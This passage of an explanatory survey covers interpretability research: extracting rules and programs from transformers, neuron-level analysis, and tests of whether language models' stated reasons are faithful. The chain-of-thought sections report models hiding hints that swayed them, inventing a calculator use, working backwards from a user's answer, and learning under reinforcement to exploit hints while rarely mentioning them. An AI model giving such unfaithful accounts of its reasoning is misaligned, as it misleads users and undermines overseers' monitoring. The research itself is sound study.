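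Retraining can also change which inputs a network relies on. If most people with a steady income also own a home, one network may rely on income and an equally accurate one on home ownership. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a Lean-checked proof that no complete ranking of such inputs can be both faithful and stable. We can still tell the applicant what this particular network relied on, but the proof is a good reason not to treat the ranking as a finding about who repays loans.

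### Dependence without a rule or a reason

If erasing the ink from a photograph of a mole changes a network's diagnosis from melanoma to harmless, the diagnosis of that photograph depended on the ink. This test gives solid evidence about one decision without requiring anyone to inspect the network's weights. It doesn't show whether ink always has this effect, or only on pale skin or next to large moles. An abductive explanation does supply a rule, but the rule is often so long that it applies to hardly any other cases.

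Knowing which inputs a decision depends on also doesn't show that the decision was right. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier, though not a neural network, to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on messages it wasn't trained on. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The explanation was informative because it exposed a bad reason, but people needed some knowledge of religion and email to recognize it as bad.

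## Rules and programs extracted from transformers

Researchers designed most extraction methods for networks that take a fixed list of inputs, such as a loan file or 57 letters of DNA. A language model handles text of varying length, in which a word near the end may depend on one near the beginning. Nearly all language models are transformers, which use attention heads to move information between positions in the text.

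A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and holds a list of numbers for each one. At each position, an attention head computes a score s for every token so far and converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

For example, three tokens with scores of 3, 0 and 0 get shares of 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The head then averages information from the tokens in these proportions and adds the result to the list at the current position. One set of learned weights determines the scores, and another determines what information the head carries across. Layers of ordinary hidden units, which researchers call neurons, sit between the attention layers and process each position separately.

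### Decompiling small transformers

Decompiling software means recovering readable code from the version that a computer runs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) decompile transformers into RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's. Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP in 2021, after earlier work in which they extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks.

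1. Rewrite the network as a program. The list of numbers at each position mixes together everything the network has computed so far, and a single number in it usually means nothing to a person. The program instead keeps a separate variable for each route that information can take through the layers, so the variables still refer to tokens or positions. Multiplying the weights along a route gives a table that shows, for instance, how strongly a head at the letter "b" favours an earlier "a". Huang and colleagues prove that the program gives the same output as the network, provided that a simple linear operation can stand in for a rescaling step called layer normalisation.
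2. Prune what has no effect. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the program can be enormous. The method puts a trainable gate on each connection and searches for gates to close without changing the answers much. It works in stages, because the full program may be too long to write out.
3. Replace learned tables with simple operations. These come from a small library that includes "the same token" and "the previous position". If nothing in the library fits, the method looks for a table of whole numbers that are mostly zero. Some operations resist this too, and then a person has to work out what they do by comparing their inputs with their outputs.

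Huang and colleagues count a program as successful if it gives the same answer as the network on at least 90% of test inputs. When an answer has several tokens, they all have to match.

One task was to find the most frequent character in a string. Given "abbcb", the extracted program represents each position as a list with a 1 for the character there and a 0 for every other character. It averages the five lists, which gives 0.2 for "a", 0.6 for "b" and 0.2 for "c". It uses these averages as scores for the possible answers, so its answer is "b". An attention head can compute this average by attending equally to every position.

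Huang and colleagues extracted a three-line program from a one-layer network whose full translation into a program had 56 lines. They extracted an equivalent program from a four-layer network whose full translation had 16,201,616 lines, so almost everything in the larger network was unnecessary for the task.

Another program recognises brackets nested at most four deep. It allows a closing bracket if opening brackets outnumber closing ones so far, another opening bracket if the surplus is less than four, and the end of the string if the numbers are equal. An attention head computes averages rather than counts, so the program measures the surplus against the start-of-string marker, which occurs exactly once. The machines that Weiss and colleagues extracted for a similar task needed an extra state for every level of nesting.

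These transformers were small, with at most four layers, and each had learned a single task. Huang and colleagues trained them on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, including sorting and copying, they found networks that handled the longer inputs, and they decompiled them. On three other tasks, the networks did not generalise to longer inputs, and decompilation failed. The researchers also trained transformers on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Networks for 14 of these languages generalised to longer strings, and decompilation worked for nine of the 14. It failed for all three languages where the networks did not generalise.

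Huang and colleagues treat the method's failures on networks that did not generalise as a finding about those networks. A network that has learned a general procedure should have a short program to find, while one that relies on tricks for short strings may have none. This is plausible, but it can't explain why the method also failed on five languages where the network did generalise. One was the language of brackets nested up to three deep. The method worked for depths of two, four and twelve, so depth three presumably has a short program as well. For depth three, simplifying the layer normalisation had impaired the network's performance.

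Huang and colleagues think a simple program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, because the model's training data are so varied. But a language model might contain small programs for particular tasks. Their program for copying a string finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that followed it. Researchers have found attention heads that do this in real language models, and call them induction heads.

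### Rules for attention in GPT-2

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules that describe features in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Features are patterns of activation that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns to pick out. The autoencoder learns to rebuild each list of activations by adding together only a few patterns from a large set.

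Suppose a feature makes the word "English" more likely. A skip-gram rule might turn the feature on when a text mentions a Canadian city and later contains the word "speaks", whatever comes between. An absence rule might suppress it if the city is Montreal. The two rules compete because an attention head's shares of attention add up to 1. If a text mentions Vancouver twice and Montreal once, and all three mentions get equal attention, two thirds of the attention favours "English" and one third counts against it. The result is a counting rule, since it depends on which kind of city the text mentions more often.

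The usual way to interpret a feature is to read texts that strongly activate it. This makes absence rules easy to miss, because those texts are unlikely to contain the word that suppresses the feature. Friedman and colleagues found the rules by calculating from the weights how much attention each pair of input features attracts, and whether that attention raises or lowers the output feature. In GPT-2's first layer, over a quarter of features had an absence rule.

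Some features are very simple. A single rule, "if" followed later by "then", explains most of one feature's behaviour. Friedman and colleagues found that about 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well, although features in later layers need more rules and fit them less closely. But their test was fairly easy, because the rules only had to distinguish the 100 passages that activated a feature most from 100 that did not activate it at all, with no borderline cases.

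The number of rules is also very large. Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each of GPT-2's 144 heads. At 100 rules per feature, that sample alone would need 1.44 million rules. Each rule predicts when a feature becomes active but includes no written description of what the feature means, so a reader would have to do more work to find out what GPT-2 does with it.

### Replacing attention heads with Python programs

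In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) recorded each head's attention patterns as a network processed simple stories. They gave a summary of each head's patterns to the language model Claude Sonnet 4 and asked it to write a Python function that would predict them from the text. Claude revised each function once after seeing its best and worst results. The researchers then tested every program on every head and kept the best match for each head. For 96% of GPT-2's heads, the best match was a program Claude had written for a different head.

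The overlap between a program's attention and a head's measures how well they match. It is the sum of the smaller of their two shares for each pair of tokens, divided by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and 0.2 to the previous one, while the program gives everything to the first. The overlap is 0.8 / (1 + 0.2), or 67%, although the program has misplaced only a fifth of the attention.

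The average overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 79% for Llama-3B (about three billion). An appendix gives lower averages of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, without explaining the difference.

Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads in the running networks with the programs, starting with the heads that the programs matched best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a network predicts the next token, by as little as 16%. Scores on multiple-choice questions didn't fall significantly until the programs had replaced 30–40% of the heads.

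Many of the heads that the programs match best do very little. They give most of their attention to the first token, and a network can often work without them. In TinyLlama, replacing the first quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity about as much as deleting them did. GPT-2 did about equally well on the multiple-choice questions whether heads were replaced with programs or deleted, until roughly half were gone. So good scores after replacing 30–40% of the heads don't show that the programs captured what those heads do.

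The programs gave lower perplexity than deletion in GPT-2 and Llama-3B at every level tested, so some of them capture something useful. But they describe only where a head attends. The network's own weights still determine what information the head carries from there, which the programs don't explain.

### Rules for a classifier built from a language model

Companies often train a language model further for one narrow job, such as filtering spam, and may need rules only for that job. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extracts such rules using the J-lens, a tool that translates activations partway through the network into words they make the network more likely to produce. If "amazing" is among the strongest of these words at some point in a message, J-Miner treats a variable named "amazing" as on. It selects the variables that best separate the model's yes and no answers and fits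 a weighted sum of them to those answers, much like the bank's small loan network.

One classifier judged whether messages were positive or negative. For "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the word "soooo" turned on the variable "amazing", but the variables "bad" and "worse" were also on and outweighed it. The classifier and the rule extracted from it both judged the message negative.

Across six yes-or-no tasks, rules with one variable agreed with the classifier on an average of 76.7% of new messages, and rules with 16 variables agreed on 88.8%. Always choosing the classifier's more common answer would have scored between 50% and 57%. The 16-variable rules agreed with the classifier on 98.3% of messages for spam but only 75% for sarcasm. When a classifier was wrong, the rules gave the same wrong answer 66% of the time. Towell and Shavlik's rules did so much less often, which makes them less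 useful for investigating mistakes. However, rules based on the words in the messages also gave the same wrong answer 51% of the time.

The variables' names can be misleading, because when a variable was on, the word it is named after appeared in the message only about 10% of the time. As with Cavalcante and Rocha's rules, someone therefore has to run the classifier to learn which variables are on before applying the rule.

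Gao and colleagues tried to remove this dependence by training a small network to guess the variables from the text. Using these guesses, the rules agreed with the classifier more often, on 91.1% of messages, although the network guessed all 16 variables correctly on only 18.4%. When they also trained the network to match the classifier's verdicts, agreement rose to 93.3% but the guesses became less accurate. Judging the explanation by fidelity alone would therefore be misleading, because it became a worse account of what was happening inside the classifier as agreement rose.

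### How distributed the knowledge is

The first premise of the opacity argument is that a network's knowledge is distributed over its weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the idea that concepts can be spread across many units goes back to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. But in the same year, Hinton also showed that single units in a trained network could represent recognisable features.

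Single neurons later came to seem much less promising. In one image-recognition network, researchers found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than features stores unrelated features in the same neurons. This is possible because a space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are almost at right angles. A network can use these almost perpendicular directions to store extra features, as long as it can tolerate some interference between them.

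If superposition is the problem, researchers can try to untangle the features with sparse autoencoders. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and extracted interpretable features from it. On this view, researchers can read the network's knowledge from such features, but not from individual neurons.

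Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, once accepted superposition but now believes the field misread the evidence. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates that in the open language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Neurons can look jumbled because of how they develop in training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

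Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and accepts that the percentage depends on what counts as one job. That is a serious weakness, because someone who looks hard enough can find a theme in almost any collection of texts. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now attributes the cat-and-car neuron to a V shape found in both. The same summary reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch.

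Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) later tested neurons more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper co-written by Cammarata. They used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in a related model. Given a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The comparison was with random text, which probably made the task easier. They also accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

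In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the network's output. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, although the texts that activate it have little in common. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

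The neurons have practical uses, which suggests that these findings are more than plausible stories. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Even so, a neuron that people can understand may not hold a whole fact. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to that fact. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons can control whether a language model makes a verb agree with its subject. No single neuron among them is the grammar rule, even though each can be described.

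Other tasks may involve far more neurons. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied, and the model's loss, or prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on lost performance to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons.

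Facts and rules are usually spread over many units, so the first premise of the opacity argument still holds. But it supports the rest of the argument less than it once seemed to. Minsky thought that spreading a concept across a network would stop other systems from finding and reasoning about it. Researchers can now often find the neurons involved in a fact and describe what they contribute, though this doesn't show that the network itself can do so.

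### What nobody has extracted from a full language model

A dictionary of neurons would not be a set of rules, because it wouldn't show how the neurons work together. Towell and Shavlik used weights to work this out in small networks, but the weights of a language model are harder to interpret. Its neurons pass information to each other through the list of numbers at each position, which has to hold a lot of information at once. Linsefors believes that superposition occurs in this shared list even if it doesn't occur in the neurons (*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, 2026).

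Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain why this would be a problem even if researchers had identified every feature perfectly. Crowding many features into the list can create strong apparent connections between features that never occur together in real text. A rule based on such a connection would describe something the network never does. A small example of the same problem is the weight for home ownership in the bank's loan network, which never changes a decision. Turner and colleagues looked for these misleading connections in a one-layer transformer.

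Nobody has produced a complete set of rules for a full language model. Friedman and colleagues' rules cover attention but not the layers of neurons between the heads, and J-Miner explains how a model chooses between a few labels but not how it writes a paragraph. Even tracing a single answer can be slow. In March 2025, Anthropic reported in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits it found for prompts of only tens of words.

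Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor*. He could be right even if Cammarata is right about 90% of neuron poles, because knowing what a neuron responds to is a small part of knowing how a model writes an essay.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into readable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has shifted towards work with nearer-term uses in safety, such as investigating why a model misbehaved. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who rely on what it writes may miss more of how it reached an answer.

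## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

If a bank used a language model to assess loans, a clerk could ask it why it had refused an applicant, and it might reply that she had missed two payments. This is a self-explanation, a network's own statement of why it gave an answer. The explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the reader, and faithful if it names what actually produced the refusal. A network trained on human writing will usually give a plausible explanation, but its plausibility is no evidence that it is faithful.

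It also matters whether a language model writes its reasons before or after its decision. The model produces one token at a time, and everything it has written so far is part of the input for the next token. Reasoning written before the decision, called a chain of thought, can therefore affect it. Reasons written afterwards can't, but they may still be true, just as a clerk can truthfully recall why he refused someone. Reasoning written first may also have no effect, if the model would have made the same decision whatever it wrote.

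### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined a model's internal computation and found that its account of its reasoning was false. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. They traced the calculation with a second network that approximates the model's neurons using more readable features, and found two parallel paths.

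The model adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One path estimates the sum, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activating a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path finds only the exact last digit, which is 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together, the two results give 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They traced the calculation again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths as before. The reply is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 with the 9. It is also a good justification, because anyone can follow the steps and confirm that the answer is 95, but it doesn't describe how the model got there.

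Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learns to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learns to explain by imitating its training text, where people describe carrying the one because schools teach that method. Hardly anyone describes guessing 92 and noticing that the answer had to end in 5. The features that do the adding develop because they help the model predict many kinds of numbers. For example, the feature for 6 and 9 also helps it work out the year a journal published its 36th volume. Training on text doesn't compare the model's explanation of a sum with the activations that produced it, so the model is likely to give the conventional explanation whether or not it is true. The shoppers who justified their choice of stockings also gave the reasons people usually give.

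This evidence is limited because the second network is only an approximation, and the method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model could be doing some carrying that they couldn't see. But in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other models and also found a method very unlike school arithmetic. Those models represent numbers as points on a helix and appear to add two numbers by manipulating their helices, a method Kantamneni and Tegmark call the "Clock" algorithm.

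### Planting a hint

Tracing is slow, so most researchers test explanations by adding a cue to the question that could influence the answer, then checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biases to reasoning problems, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. The biases systematically influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

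Young's version of the test has four steps.

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to the one in the hint.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of kept cases that pass the last step. It excludes questions on which the hint had no effect, because there was no influence for the reasoning to report.

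The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested two reasoning models, a type trained to write long chains of thought before answering. The questions came from a general knowledge exam and a set of graduate science problems, and the tests used six kinds of hint. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to a lack of space.

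Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. Five kinds of hint changed 10,276 answers in total. That count excludes a sixth kind, which only reordered the options and rarely worked. Young checked the reasoning in two ways. In one, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", and a panel of three language models judged only the cases where the program found none.

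| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
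| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In the second row, the phrase search counts any mention of the professor's opinion, while Sonnet judged whether the reasoning relied on it. The models apparently mention the professor almost every time, but in nearly half of these cases they then argue for the professor's answer as if the opinion had played no part. This is like a loan officer writing that the manager dislikes an applicant, then giving three other reasons for refusing her.

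How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends heavily on the kind of hint. Sonnet acknowledged hints that put social pressure on it least often and hints that involved breaking rules most often. Young cites a more extreme example from Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

These percentages depend on the test as well as the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' test, but 74.8% in Young's with Sonnet as the judge and 94.8% with the phrase search. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the tests, and that Sonnet used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Young ran each question only once with each hint, so some answers may have changed for reasons other than the hint. In those cases, it was correct for the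 model's reasoning to leave the hint out.

### Whether faithfulness has improved

The rates depend so much on the test that only models given the same test can be compared fairly. Young's study allows two such comparisons between a newer model and an older one. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, from December 2025, scored 89.9% against 74.8% for the older DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% against 56.3% for its predecessor QwQ-32B. Both newer models did better, but two pairs are weak evidence of a trend. The number of parameters a model uses for each token explained almost none of the variation in scores among the 12 models.

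These scores describe the chain of thought, which many users never read. Young also searched both the chain of thought and the final answer for phrases about the hint. On average, about 87.5% of the chains of thought contained such a phrase, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of cases where a hint changed the answer, only the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and in 11.8% neither the reasoning nor the answer did.

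The final answers of DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint 72.5% of the time, while those of the newer DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale mentioned it 5.3% of the time. Young takes gaps like this as a sign that the models suppress the acknowledgement. But they might just be writing shorter answers, since the prompt asked them to select one option and didn't ask for an explanation. Either way, a rejected applicant who saw only the bank's final letter would learn less from the newer model.

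The test no longer works on some of the strongest models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that it relies on a weakness that disappears as models improve. If a model ignores the professor, there is no influence for its reasoning to leave out. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which says "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness." Ignoring the professor makes a model's answers better, but it leaves open whether its explanations are any more faithful. The test still works on other models. In Young's study, hints changed between 20% and 45% of each model's answers, and Qwen3.5-27B, one of the newer models, was the most easily swayed.

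Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, so the arguments can't have determined the answers. The highest rate was 13%, for one commercial model, compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning switched on.

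The same Claude model left out three quarters of the hints that swayed it, but that rate is not directly comparable with the one Arcuschin and colleagues found. The hint test counts only cases in which something improper is known to have changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all the questions they asked. A model could do badly on the hint test and still give unfaithful reasons very rarely in ordinary use. The test by Arcuschin and colleagues also catches only bias that shows up as a contradiction.

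Arcuschin and colleagues also examined mathematical reasoning that contained a plainly illogical step, and asked the models to grade their own work in a fresh conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, flagged a step in all 13 of the questions where people had confirmed such an error. They conclude that the strongest models are aware of their mistakes. But the model also flagged a step in 40 of the other 56 questions, so it may have flagged steps too readily.

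### Predicting the model's next answer

A hint test checks for one cause that the researchers planted. A counterfactual test, which needs no planted cause, measures whether an explanation helps a reader predict how the model will answer a related question. For example, if the model refuses an applicant and cites her missed payments, the reader should expect it to approve a similar applicant with no missed payments.

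Some of a model's answers to new questions are easy to guess without any explanation, so the test has two stages, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out. The reader first sees the original question and the model's answer, then predicts how the model will answer a new question. The reader then sees the explanation and predicts again. Only the improvement between the two predictions counts in the explanation's favour. The readers can be people or other language models, and Hong and Roth (2026) used both in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*

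Mayne and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, on 18 models from five families. They took real records about matters such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and paired each one with another that differed in at most two details. Five smaller language models acted as readers. The score is the share of the readers' mistakes that the explanation removes:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

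If readers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, their mistakes fall from 20 in a hundred to 14, and the score is 6/20, or 30%.

Every model's explanations helped. Their scores, meaning the share of mistakes they removed, ranged from 11% to 36.5%. They helped most with predictions about diabetes (42.8%) and least with moral dilemmas (6%). Chains of thought led to the same conclusion as explanations written for the user. Some of the remaining mistakes were unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. But for Gemma 3 27B, a reader who always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 91%, compared with 34.9% for the explanations. Not all of that gap is unfaithfulness, since a short explanation can be true but omit the detail that changes in the next question.

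Some explanations misled readers. In roughly 6% to 9% of cases for the larger models, and up to 15% for the smallest, all five readers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. One case involved a car that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Its choice seems to have depended on the pedestrians' sex, which it didn't mention, rather than on the principle it gave. This is the sort of omission that a rejected job applicant would worry about, and it occurred without a planted hint.

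This was not the usual pattern across the datasets, though. In the income task, changes to education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, but changes to race, sex or age didn't. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts, rather than covering up a social bias.

A good score doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the readers did nearly as well. For the GPT-5 family, the score fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. So most of the benefit comes from having any sensible explanation of the answer. Whether the small remaining benefit shows that a model has special knowledge of itself is a separate question.

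The addition case is harder for this kind of test. Anyone who believed that Claude carries the one would correctly predict its answers to other sums, because carrying the one and combining the two paths both give the right total. A test based only on answers can't distinguish the two methods, just as TREPAN couldn't have distinguished two networks that gave the same output for every input.

The tables that Mayne and colleagues used also make explanation fairly easy, because an explanation only has to pick a few facts from each case's short list. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looks at stranger behaviour. Its program searches ordinary conversations for something unexpected, then edits the prompt and runs the model again to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain code that picks a random number, and it misstated the range in 26 of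 30 attempts. When the program renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The names had caused the mistake, although they don't affect what the code does.

On cases like this, explanations from models without special training didn't help a reader predict the effect of an edit, and neither did three tools that describe a model's activations in words. The tools' descriptions nearly always included both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. This result narrows Mayne and colleagues' finding but doesn't contradict it. Models can often give useful reasons for a routine judgement about a patient or an employee, but they seem much worse at explaining their odd mistakes, which are what people most want explained.

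Karvonen and colleagues also warn against relying only on tests with planted hints. They cite a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points on such tests but only 2 on a broader set of questions.

### When the written steps do the work

Written reasoning is more likely to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before it produces the next one. To multiply two long numbers, it may have to write down the partial results and read them back, as a person does with pencil and paper. The written steps are then part of the calculation, so a mistake in one of them should make the answer wrong.

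Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested this by corrupting the reasoning of 13 models partway through mathematical problems. A false calculation lowered the accuracy of small models by 50–60%, while unnecessary extra steps lowered it by at most 6%. So the small models were using the numbers they had written, and were not simply thrown off by any interference. Larger models lost much less accuracy from a false calculation. They may have noticed the error and corrected it, or worked out the answer without needing the text.

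The task's difficulty probably determines which of these happens. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which also injects errors into the reasoning, reports that difficulty influences how much the written steps affect what follows. According to Young, Lanham and colleagues cut short, altered and reworded the reasoning of Claude models and found that its effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task.

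Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's chain of thought with the internal features that produced its answers. The two matched when the model had to find the square root of 0.64, which it can do. Another problem required it to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly, and multiply it by 5. Without help, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation. When the user mentioned getting 4 as the final answer, the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine.

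The researchers then changed the number that the user suggested. On the cosine problem, the model's reasoning arrived at the new number every time. On the square root problem, it kept to the right answer despite some second-guessing. A chain of thought can therefore fail on both easy and impossible problems, because the model may not need it for an easy problem and may have no real reasoning to record on an impossible one.

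Hint tests are mostly easy tasks, because a model can copy the answer from the prompt without a long calculation. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin that fits this view. They trained simple classifiers on a model's activations from before it had written any reasoning. The classifiers predicted whether the model would use a hint as accurately as a language model that read the entire chain of thought. The low rates in hint tests may therefore be a poor guide to reasoning about a proof or a long calculation, where the model has to write down intermediate steps.

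A model's stated reasons can be real even if it omits a hint that influenced its answer. It might recall three correct facts about a chemical reaction, lean towards option C because of them, and settle on C because a professor agreed. If it mentions only the chemistry, its explanation is incomplete, but the chemistry still contributed. The omission matters little to a student who wants to learn about the reaction, but it hides what someone checking the model for undue deference to professors needs to know.

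For that second reader, Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning can be very useful for monitoring a model without mirroring its computation exactly, as long as misconduct shows up in it often enough for someone to catch it. But training can undermine this kind of monitoring. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

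## Whether a network has special access to its own workings

A network has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can report that fact better than an outside observer with comparable information. A model can explain itself accurately without such access, because an outsider might have guessed the same thing. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one from an unrelated model, readers predicted the first model's behaviour almost as well.

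A language model that assesses loans could report several things about itself. It could predict that it would refuse a certain applicant, which may only require working out its answer early. It could describe a tendency it acquired in training, such as giving more weight to missed payments than to income, which may be a stored fact it can recall. It could also report what is active inside it while it reads the applicant's file. Only this last kind of report has to draw on the model's activations at that moment.

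### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models what they would do in hypothetical situations. For example, a model reads the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and has to give the second letter of the word it would add. If it would add "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The researchers asked for a letter because a model could give the whole word just by completing the sentence. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

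The researchers trained Llama 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new sets of questions, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately (49.4%) than Llama did (36.6%). Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap.

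After further training made GPT-4o answer more like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although nobody had trained it on questions about the new behaviour. This means the models had not simply memorised facts about themselves.

Binder and colleagues suspect that a model does this by simulating itself, working out "Fuji" internally and then picking out the second letter. This would explain why the models failed on questions about long answers, such as what the main character would be called in a story they wrote. A model can probably work out one word in advance, but not a whole story.

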